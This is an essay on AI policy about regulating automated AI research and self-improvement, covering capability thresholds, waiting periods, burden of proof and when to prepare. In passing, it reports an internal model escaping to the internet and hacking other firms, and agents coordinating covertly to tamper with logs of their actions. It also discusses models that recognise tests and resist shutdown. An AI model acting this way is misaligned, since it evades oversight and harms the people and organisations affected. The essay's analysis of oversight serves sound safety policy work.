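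For example, a company that used 40% of its chips for automated research might cut that to 10% and use the rest to serve hospitals and engineering firms. AI could still improve much faster than it does today, so this is different from a pause.

IFP does not think present evidence justifies the second step. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to write guidelines now that set thresholds and required levels of human oversight. But under its proposal, crossing a threshold would only prompt officials to consider shifting resources. If they then took several months to decide, the rule would lose much of its advantage over ordinary lawmaking.

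It is also unclear who would see the indicator. IFP reports that the AI safety laws in California and New York don't require companies to disclose anything specific to automated research. Neither law would have made OpenAI disclose an incident in which one of its internal models reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. Yet IFP recommends against legal requirements to publish most data about automation, and would limit them to matters such as risk management and incidents. I think IFP's main reason for wanting thresholds is also a reason to require more disclosure than that. Chan and colleagues would require companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models improve, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. Companies could give the sensitive figures only to a regulator.

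Incidents can also serve as indicators. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. An incident is harder to dispute than a forecast, but it gives early warning only if small failures come before large ones. A rule based on incidents also gives companies a reason to put less effort into finding them.

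### Products that change after approval

Regulators in other fields already approve products that will change later. Since December 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. Under the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

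Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners, as long as each version still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a separate set of test scans. If a version passes, the company can release it without applying again. The company needs a new approval if it wants the software to look for tumours as well, because the plan does not cover that.

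The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A change after the system goes on sale counts as a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider must then have the system assessed again. If a system keeps learning while in use, changes that its provider determined in advance and documented do not count.

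Neither approach requires anyone to predict exactly how the product will change. The FDA doesn't need to know what the stroke software's weights will be after retraining, because the plan sets a bound on the result. This works because the task stays the same and a hospital can find out later who had a stroke. A laboratory that trains a more capable general model usually wants it to do things that the old one couldn't, and a plan can't list those changes. Moser and colleagues also showed that every update can pass a repeated test while abilities that the test leaves out get worse.

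Both systems also apply mainly to products on the market. The AI Act exempts most research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but self-improvement would happen inside a laboratory, perhaps months before any customer saw the result.

A regulator could still borrow the idea of approving a range of changes in advance. It might let a laboratory replace its internal research model freely, provided the new model can't complete tasks more than 1.5 times as long as those the last reviewed model could complete. If that task length doubled every 3.6 months, the laboratory would need a new review about every nine weeks. If it doubled every month, the laboratory would need one every 18 days, and a regulator that took two months over each review would automatically slow the laboratory down. The rule would get stricter as progress accelerated, without anyone having to forecast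 the acceleration.

### How early the indicator has to move

While people take T months to respond, capability rises by a factor of 2^(T/d), where d is the doubling time in months. The table measures capability by the length of task AI can complete and uses METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Delay | Typical use of the time | Rise in capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | The wait Anthropic has adopted | 1.1 times |
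| 60 days | Shorter end of Amodei's proposed wait | 1.5 times |
| 90 days | Longer end of that proposal | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | A fast piece of legislation | 10 times |
| 2 years | A more usual one | 100 times |

Conditional rules let legislators do the slow work of drafting before an indicator is crossed. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. With rules already in place, a regulator who acts within 90 days of the crossing is dealing with systems not much more capable than those that crossed it. If a parliament starts drafting only after the crossing, AI will be able to do tasks ten or a hundred times as long by the time the law is finished.

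They still need an alarm set at the right level. If the danger begins at level D, and people need T months to confirm the reading and carry out the response, the rule must take effect no later than

D × 2^(−T/d).

Suppose the danger begins when AI can complete a year's work, about 2,000 hours. The table gives the latest safe trigger for METR's doubling time and for a doubling time half as long.

| Time needed to respond | Trigger if capability doubles every 3.6 months | Trigger if it doubles every 1.8 months |
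| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1,120 hours | 630 hours |
| 6 months | 630 hours | 200 hours |
| 12 months | 200 hours | 20 hours |

The 20 hours in the last row is less than public models could already do in November 2026, so someone who expected the faster growth and needed a year to respond would have to start immediately.

Anyone who sets the trigger must also assume a doubling time, which self-improvement might change. If officials choose 630 hours because they need six months, and the doubling time then halves, they get only three months. A second trigger based on the doubling time itself can guard against this. But measuring a change of pace takes several models, so a cautious official might prefer to set the first trigger lower and accept more false alarms. That is reasonable if the response imposes little burden, such as extra inspections, but harder to justify if the response is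 a halt to research.

Public models are a poor gauge for triggering rules because they lag behind the models that laboratories use internally. If the lag is six months and capability doubles every 3.6 months, a rule triggered when public models reach 630 hours would take effect when internal models had already reached 2,000 hours.

### What a waiting period buys

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in AI development but proposes a "speed limit" on self-improvement. Whenever a company trained a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait before using that model to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. This trigger is simpler than most of the thresholds above because it requires showing only that the new model is significantly more capable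 than earlier ones, not that it is dangerous.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it may lengthen. The company also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In October, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) had interpreted the company's prospectus to mean that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own, but the gap between 14 days and 60 suggests that it sees a limit to how much it can do alone.

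Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates these measures using a model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The figures are medians of wide ranges.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout a takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
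| 60 to 90-day wait from January 2027, after every improvement | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By contrast, the forecasters estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though they think this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so when training starts in January, the company can use the methods developed in those six weeks, which makes up for most of the lost time. A waiting period has more effect because it slows the research itself and applies again to each new model.

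Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei nevertheless calls the six weeks "very substantial". That may well be true for a company in a race. Anthropic also used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That might reduce the risk more than two or three days' delay would, though we can't tell from the number how serious the issues were.

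In Lifland's figures, a wait delays full automation of AI research by roughly its own length and automation of office work by about twice that. If this held for longer waits, delaying full automation by a year would take a wait of about a year. Lifland wants a longer wait than the 14 days Amodei proposes. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the proposal much more harshly. Even if a takeoff lasts six more generations, which he considers an optimistic assumption, six waits of 14 days would add up to at most 84 days.

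The real delay would be shorter, because the laboratory can keep using its old model during the wait. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days costs the laboratory

w × (1 − 1/s)

days of progress. With a 75-day wait, a model that speeds up research by 20% costs it about 12 days, while one that triples the speed costs it 50. The wait is therefore cheap if self-improvement is weak and expensive if it is strong, which is how a rule written under uncertainty ought to behave.

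A waiting period also limits how many generations can follow one another in a year, if each has to help build the next. It doesn't limit how large each improvement is. The table assumes a separate rule that allows each generation to be at most 1.5 times as capable as the last.

| Wait | Most generations in a year | Largest possible rise in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 26 | about 38,000 times |
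| 60 days | 6 | 11 times |
| 90 days | 4 | 5 times |

At the present pace of about ten times a year, the 60-day wait would hardly slow anyone down, but it would limit how much the pace could increase. The 14-day wait is too short to limit it much. Training time would slow the process in practice, but a laboratory can shorten training time, unlike a legal wait.

The rule could also fail because of its wording. If only "significantly" better models have to wait, a laboratory could avoid the wait by making many small improvements. After five successive improvements of 10%, its model would be 61% better. Lifland's estimate for the 60 to 90 days generously assumes that every increment counts. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

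### Who has to prove what

Even a well-timed rule must specify who has to produce the evidence. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A drug company, by contrast, must show that its product is safe and effective before selling it. Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry are closer to the rule for medicines, because they call on a developer whose AI can automate research to make a "strong argument" that neither its users, nor its employees, nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe.

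Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test fails 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous rises to about 67%. If it passes, the chance falls to about 5%. Neither result would be enough for the state if it had to show a 90% chance of danger to block the model, or for the developer if it had to show a chance below 1% to use it. So after one test, the model would be allowed under the first rule and blocked under the second.

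More tests would help if they were independent. Two failures in a row would raise the chance of danger to about 94%, and three passes would lower it to about 0.3%. But if dangerous models learn to recognise tests and then fail them no more often than safe ones do, the chance stays at 20% no matter how many tests are run. A rule that requires the state to prove danger would then let every such model through, while a rule that requires the developer to prove safety would amount to a ban.

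The standard in the draft bill has two further problems when behaviour is hard to predict. First, the state would have to prove its case without seeing most of the evidence, which the company holds. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic just to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Second, a danger that is already imminent leaves little time to respond. Courts can issue emergency orders within days, but only if someone brings them convincing evidence in that time.

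Amodei's November proposal, which Lifland quotes, sets a lower threshold. The government could use a well-defined administrative process to block the release or internal use of models that pose an "unacceptable risk to the public". Companies would also have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, so officials would at least have some evidence to start with. Lifland supports the power but expects disputes over how to use it, because the science of assessing these risks is so immature.

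For that reason Lifland's group prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips without predicting what any model will do. But better software gets more out of the same chips. If software efficiency doubles every four and a half months, as Chan and colleagues estimate for training, a fixed cap still allows effective computing to rise about sixfold each year, so the government would have to keep lowering the cap.

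Courts could instead hold companies liable after harm occurs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from being sued, and that lawsuits alone are not enough. Lawsuits give companies a reason to look for dangers that regulators have missed. But no company could pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit is least effective at deterring the largest harms.

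Putting the burden of proof on the developer is therefore most defensible for the few steps that nobody could undo. For ordinary product releases, it makes more sense to require the state to justify intervening. Even for irreversible steps, requiring developers to predict everything a model might do would amount to a permanent ban. They could more realistically show that they can see what the system is doing, limit which machines it can reach, and stop it. An inspector can test part of this by ordering an unannounced shutdown and timing it. The drill would not show how the system would behave if it were trying to avoid shutdown, so the developer would also need evidence that the controls hold when a capable model is told to get past them.

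## What is worth doing before the uncertainty resolves

Preparation is easier to justify on weak evidence than a binding limit, because it doesn't restrict what companies do now. It gives a government information, staff, tools or plans that it might need later. A shutdown drill, for example, needs inspectors who understand data centres and a law that lets them in, and arranging both could take years. Preparation does cost money, and some of it will be wasted.

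### Why the window might close

Chan and colleagues end their paper by warning that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close". The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close*.

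Their main reason is that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up, and AI might change completely in that time. Dangers may also speed up more than defences do. AI could help people design viruses and vaccines equally fast, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time. Defenders have a better chance in computer security, where most of the work on both sides is digital.

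People might also become less able to act. As AI takes over research, the staff who used to do it get less practice at finding faults. If a state or company gets far enough ahead to easily outwit courts, rivals and regulators, they might no longer be able to restrain it. A rival state that fears this could attack first. An agreement would probably be easier to reach before anyone has a large lead.

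Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, illustrates the problem with a thought experiment in which the last century happens ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier than the one they reached. Leaders in an intelligence explosion might have very good AI advisers, but they would still have to read the advice, agree among themselves and persuade other people.

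Chan and colleagues are cautious about how likely this is. They think AI might far surpass people in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it does so generally, which would give society more time. Slow experiments, supply chains and regulation might delay new technologies even if AI improved very fast. AI could also speed up safety research and help governments respond, and if powerful AI spread widely, no single state or company might gain a decisive lead.

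The warning is more defensible if it means that governments would have to rely mostly on tools they had built before an explosion began, not that nobody could act during one. The paper itself recommends powers for use during an explosion, such as the power to pause particular research jobs in a data centre. Because governments build things slowly, the weaker claim holds for any very fast acceleration, whether or not it ever becomes an explosion. But it doesn't tell anyone when it will be too late to start building, and that point is much later for some tools than for others. A health ministry can issue emergency advice within a day, but an inspection system that two rival countries trust would take more than a month to build.

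### What the paper recommends

The first of three groups of recommendations from Chan and colleagues is about finding out what is happening inside AI companies. Besides the reports on automation that the paper would require, independent auditors or supervisors could work permanently inside some companies, as US nuclear inspectors do at power stations. They could examine incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of these, mostly without known harm in the real world, according to Olson (2026) in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*.

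Other measures would steer or slow automated research. Companies might have to run some of it on networks with no outside connection. The paper's example of the risk is OpenAI's hacking incident, in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Governments could also prepare to verify international agreements, share incident reports and state in advance how they would respond if a rival scaled up automated research.

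The remaining measures are for coping with the effects. Governments would write emergency plans for mass unemployment, conflict or loss of control over AI, and learn to use AI safely in their own work. They would also pay for medical defences against engineered diseases, and make sure citizens have AI tools good enough to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI by the state.

Some of these measures are preparation, such as building the means to pause a research job, which restricts nobody until someone uses it. Others, such as a rule that moves research onto isolated networks, limit companies from the first day. The paper recommends that policymakers consider both. It also warns that a badly designed power could let a government slow every company except a favourite, which is a risk even if the power goes unused for years.

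War games are one of the cheapest items on the list. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws together 26 games in which players had to respond to severe economic disruption caused by AI. Such games can show officials which powers and information they lack. They are weaker evidence about what would work, because they record what the players thought was necessary.

### What can wait for better AI

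Forethought accepts that if AI will soon be much better than people at research and drafting, it might make sense to leave some problems to it, but gives three reasons why others can't wait. A problem may arise before any AI is both capable enough to solve it and safe enough to trust. The chance to solve it may disappear early, as with an agreement to share power that no side would sign after winning. Or AI's help may come too late or go unused, for example because a government's rules make it hard for officials to use advanced AI.

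The table applies this test to three possible projects.

| | Tools to verify an international agreement | Security for model weights | A detailed legal code for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the problem arise early? | Probably, if countries want to limit automated research | Yes, the weights are already worth stealing | Only in part |
| Does the chance to solve it disappear early? | Yes, if one side gets far ahead | Yes, nobody can take back a stolen copy | For a few basic questions |
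| Could AI's help come too late or go unused? | Yes, because rivals must trust the tools | For buildings and staff, but less so for software | Less likely, since AI can draft quickly |
| When to start | Now | Now | Now for who decides, later for most details |

Verification tools have the strongest case for an early start. IFP thinks a government can probably enforce rules on its own companies through the threat of legal action, but needs better tools to check what other countries are doing. It proposes that the US government and industry jointly build prototypes and a data centre whose work inspectors can fully verify, offer prizes, and let outsiders test equipment on real AI chips. Chinese and American engineers would have good reason to distrust a monitoring device designed by the other country's AI, and would want time to take it apart, even though later AI might design a better device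 in an afternoon.

The case for protecting weights is nearly as strong. A thief who copies them gets a working model without paying to train it, and safeguards added later to the original won't apply to the copy. IFP expects automated research to make weights and unpublished methods more attractive targets for foreign spies, rival companies and AI agents trying to improve themselves. It recommends that US agencies and outside experts agree on security guidelines and test them in a government facility. Some of this work, such as finding flaws in software, can wait because AI is already good at it and later models should be better. But vetting staff, redesigning buildings and replacing insecure hardware will take months however good the models get.

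Most of a detailed legal code can wait. A legislator writing rules in 2026 for contracts between AI agents would have to guess what those agents will be able to do and how they will go wrong, and even a good guess might become outdated within a few generations of AI. Better AI could also draft and compare thousands of versions of the rules once the facts were clearer.

Forethought nevertheless wants people to start designing institutions early for some new legal questions, including what rights digital beings should have and who may claim resources in space. By the time a parliament first asks whether AI systems have interests of their own, companies may own millions of them and have a great deal to lose if the answer is yes. A parliament could leave the answer until later but decide early who will give it, and forbid irreversible steps in the meantime.

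The test requires guessing when trustworthy AI help will arrive, which nobody can forecast well, so it is most useful when the answer doesn't depend much on that date. For example, the theft of a model's weights can't be undone, whether good AI advisers arrive in 2028 or 2038.

### When early work pays

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when people should do different kinds of work on existential risks, which could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He found one general reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help, so early work may address the wrong risk, use the wrong approach or duplicate what others would have done anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

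Several reasons favour starting early. A change of course brings more benefit the sooner it happens. Skills and well-run organisations keep producing benefits, and early work can attract more people and money. Some work has to happen in sequence, like building the floors of a skyscraper, so adding workers at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord concluded that people should begin mainly by choosing a direction and building general capacity, and leave most specialised work until later.

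The less far ahead officials can predict what they will need, the less they can rely on waiting until they know. They can wait only if the job takes no longer than the period they can predict. If they can predict 12 months ahead, they can wait to design a six-month testing programme, but not to build a secure data centre that takes three years. If they can predict only four months ahead, they can't wait to do either. Starting before they know is a gamble, worth taking only if the chance of having chosen the right job is greater than the job's cost divided by its benefit. For example, a job that costs 2 and would be worth 10 needs a better than 20% chance of being the right one.

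Choosing a direction also gets harder when nobody can see far ahead. A government that can forecast only two years out shouldn't commit to a ten-year plan, but it can still rule out poor directions and decide how often to review its policy. If the pace of AI progress doubles, an annual review covers twice as much change, so reviews need to become more frequent.

Building general capacity depends least on being able to predict far ahead. Officials who understand how companies train models will be useful in many possible futures, and so will unallocated money. But capacity takes time to become useful, and there may be little time left. Being unable to predict far ahead doesn't by itself mean that an intelligence explosion is near, but the two are easy to confuse and call for different responses. Someone who expects 20 years of slow but unpredictable change should build capacity, whereas two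 years of fast change would require people who can already do the work.

The difference is largest for work that grows. Ord suggests that an hour spent building a movement might bring in a hundred extra hours later. At a growth rate of 30% a year, that would take about 17.5 years, and after three years one hour would have grown to only about 2.2 hours.

Ord was least sure about work that has to happen in sequence, because business examples suggested it needed at most a couple of years' head start. So short a head start looked unimportant in 2014, when surveyed experts typically expected roughly human-level AI in 2040 or 2050. But IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic now expect fully automated AI research by 2028, and that a simple METR model puts over 99% automation at 2032. A couple of years is a large part of the time these forecasts leave. Engineers would have to design a verification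 device, build it, let rivals attack it, fix it and install it. If each step took six months, the work would take two and a half years, and hiring more engineers wouldn't let them do the steps out of order.

Governments don't know whether to plan for an early intelligence explosion or a late one. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that this uncertainty is a reason to start work early and to favour risks that might arrive early. Suppose people will have done 200 person-years of work on a danger if it arrives early, and 2,000 if it arrives late. If the value of an extra person-year is inversely proportional to the total, it is worth ten times as much in the early case. So even if the early case has only a 20% chance, an extra person-year spent preparing for it has 2.5 times the expected value of one spent on the late case. The argument fails if the early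 case leaves too little time for useful work.

By Ord's own reasoning, people should now do much more direct work than he recommended in 2014. The balance has shifted from training future experts towards using present ones, because the forecast dates for advanced AI are closer and the systems people need to study already exist.

### Two ways to choose measures

A government can't do everything on these lists, so it needs some way to choose. IFP proposes five criteria. A policy should:

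1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous;
4. not put more cautious laboratories and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
5. not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

IFP uses these criteria to make 23 recommendations in seven areas. One is to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, enough for the 184 staff that IFP had earlier proposed. This fits the third criterion well because a government needs people who understand AI even if progress levels off. Others are more debatable, such as tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, which IFP wants to give the United States more time and leverage. These controls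 would also put a more cautious country at a disadvantage if it depended on American chips.

RAND, a US research organisation that often advises the government, compares broad strategies rather than individual measures. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises its "Freedom of Action" strategy, which aims to keep many courses open until people know which is best. RAND describes seven courses, and the best choice depends on five things that nobody yet knows. The courses include leaving safety to markets and competition, developing superintelligence jointly with China, and a verified global halt. The last resort is to build protected settlements where some people could survive if everything else failed.

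| What nobody knows | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is serious danger close? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and using advanced AI is more attractive | Restrain AI or find other ways to protect people |
| Can countries agree to hold back? | Negotiate | Only coercion can restrain them |
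| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Going it alone may make sense for a country that can keep the lead | Nobody can dictate terms |
| Can technology controls stop AI programmes? | Deterrence is possible | Some can continue while others hold back |

To keep these courses open, RAND recommends investing in AI safety, ways to monitor and verify AI development, modernising national security agencies, and helping citizens and companies respond to crises. Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, concludes that this will cost a lot of money. He compares present US policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes, seatbelts or headlights.

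The two approaches can rank the same measures differently. Suppose measure A costs 2 and is worth 3 whatever happens. Measure B also costs 2, but is worth 30 in one future out of five and nothing in the others. The average net benefit is 1 for A and 4 for B. IFP's third criterion clearly favours A, and allows B only if 2 counts as a low cost. RAND's approach favours B if it is the only measure that makes some strategy possible. Verification tools are a real example of B, because they may be nearly useless unless countries want an agreement, and hard to replace if they do.

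A weakness of RAND's approach is that keeping one option open can close another. If the United States prepares to destroy foreign AI programmes, as one of the seven strategies would require, China may be less willing to develop AI jointly with it. Trying to keep every option open also gives officials an excuse never to choose, even though some options expire. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a narrower RAND strategy that prioritises avoiding disaster. It tries neither to win the race to advanced AI nor to slow it, so it should create fewer conflicts between options.

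Officials would do better to use RAND's list to notice missing measures and IFP's criteria to reject bad ones. Each year, they could ask which of the seven strategies they would be unable to carry out two years later, and whether a small investment would change that. They should still turn down investments that fail IFP's fifth criterion, because a power that is easy to abuse can do harm whether or not AI becomes dangerous.

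### Reasons to leave it until later

Hanson, one of Vinge's critics, has long argued that most work on controlling AI is premature. People can deal with a problem with much less effort once they see what form it takes, and early researchers may prepare for systems that nobody builds. For example, researchers spent years on the Löbian obstacle, a problem for AI systems that rely on formal proofs, but companies went on to build systems that don't rely on them.

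This objection is strongest against technical work on imagined systems and weakest against work that doesn't depend on a system's design. Incident reports, secure buildings and inspectors with access to data centres would be useful for many kinds of AI. Hanson also makes an exception for the case where one system improves very suddenly, because people would then have no chance to wait and see. Whether that will happen is still disputed, but the objection is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2014, because researchers can now study systems that do part of the work of building their successors.

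Early institutions may also become hard to change, as technologies do in Collingridge's dilemma, or serve the companies they are supposed to watch. IFP tries to avoid this by giving its testing centre expertise and advisory influence instead of broad regulatory powers. But IFP would also let the centre place staff inside AI companies and fund some of their safety research. Officials who advise, fund and test the same companies may find it hard to write a damaging report about them. Another agency could handle the funding instead. Parliaments can also make a law expire after three years unless they renew it, and leave technical thresholds to rules that are easier to change.

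Waiting doesn't remove these risks. IFP points out that if something goes badly wrong first, frightened politicians may adopt crude measures such as a ban on AI data centres. A parliament that sets up an agency in the week after a disaster is likely to give it wider powers and less scrutiny than if it had debated the agency beforehand. This is a good argument against delaying regulation, but it doesn't answer people who think regulation will never be necessary.

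A harder objection to answer is that AI labour may become so abundant that safety work done by people now would save little time later. If 1,000 people work on AI safety for three years, they do 3,000 person-years of work. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's chips could eventually do the work of about 20 million researchers. If the company used 1% of that capacity for safety, it could do the same amount of work in about five and a half days.

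But if the first systems able to do this research needed a thousand times the computing power the estimate assumes, the same 1% would take 15 years to do the work, and people's earlier efforts would matter a great deal. Companies might also use nearly all their AI labour to make AI more capable, unless someone had given them a reason not to.

Even with cheap AI labour, someone has to judge whether the results are right. Millions of AI researchers could quickly produce a thousand safety plans, but officials who couldn't test them wouldn't know which to adopt. More thinking also can't reduce a treaty negotiation to a few hours or make a rival trust an inspector. The objection therefore holds for much of today's technical research, especially research that later AI could easily repeat and people could easily check, but not for trust, construction and law, where the delay doesn't come from a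 shortage of researchers.

People can also prepare now to use AI labour well. Researchers could write tests that show whether an AI's safety work is sound, including tests with deliberately planted errors. Governments could remove rules that would stop officials from using AI advice in a crisis, and practise using it on smaller problems first. Forethought recommends building AI tools for negotiation and decision-making early enough that people are already using them when they need them most. Otherwise, officials will have to learn how far to trust the tools while dealing with an emergency.
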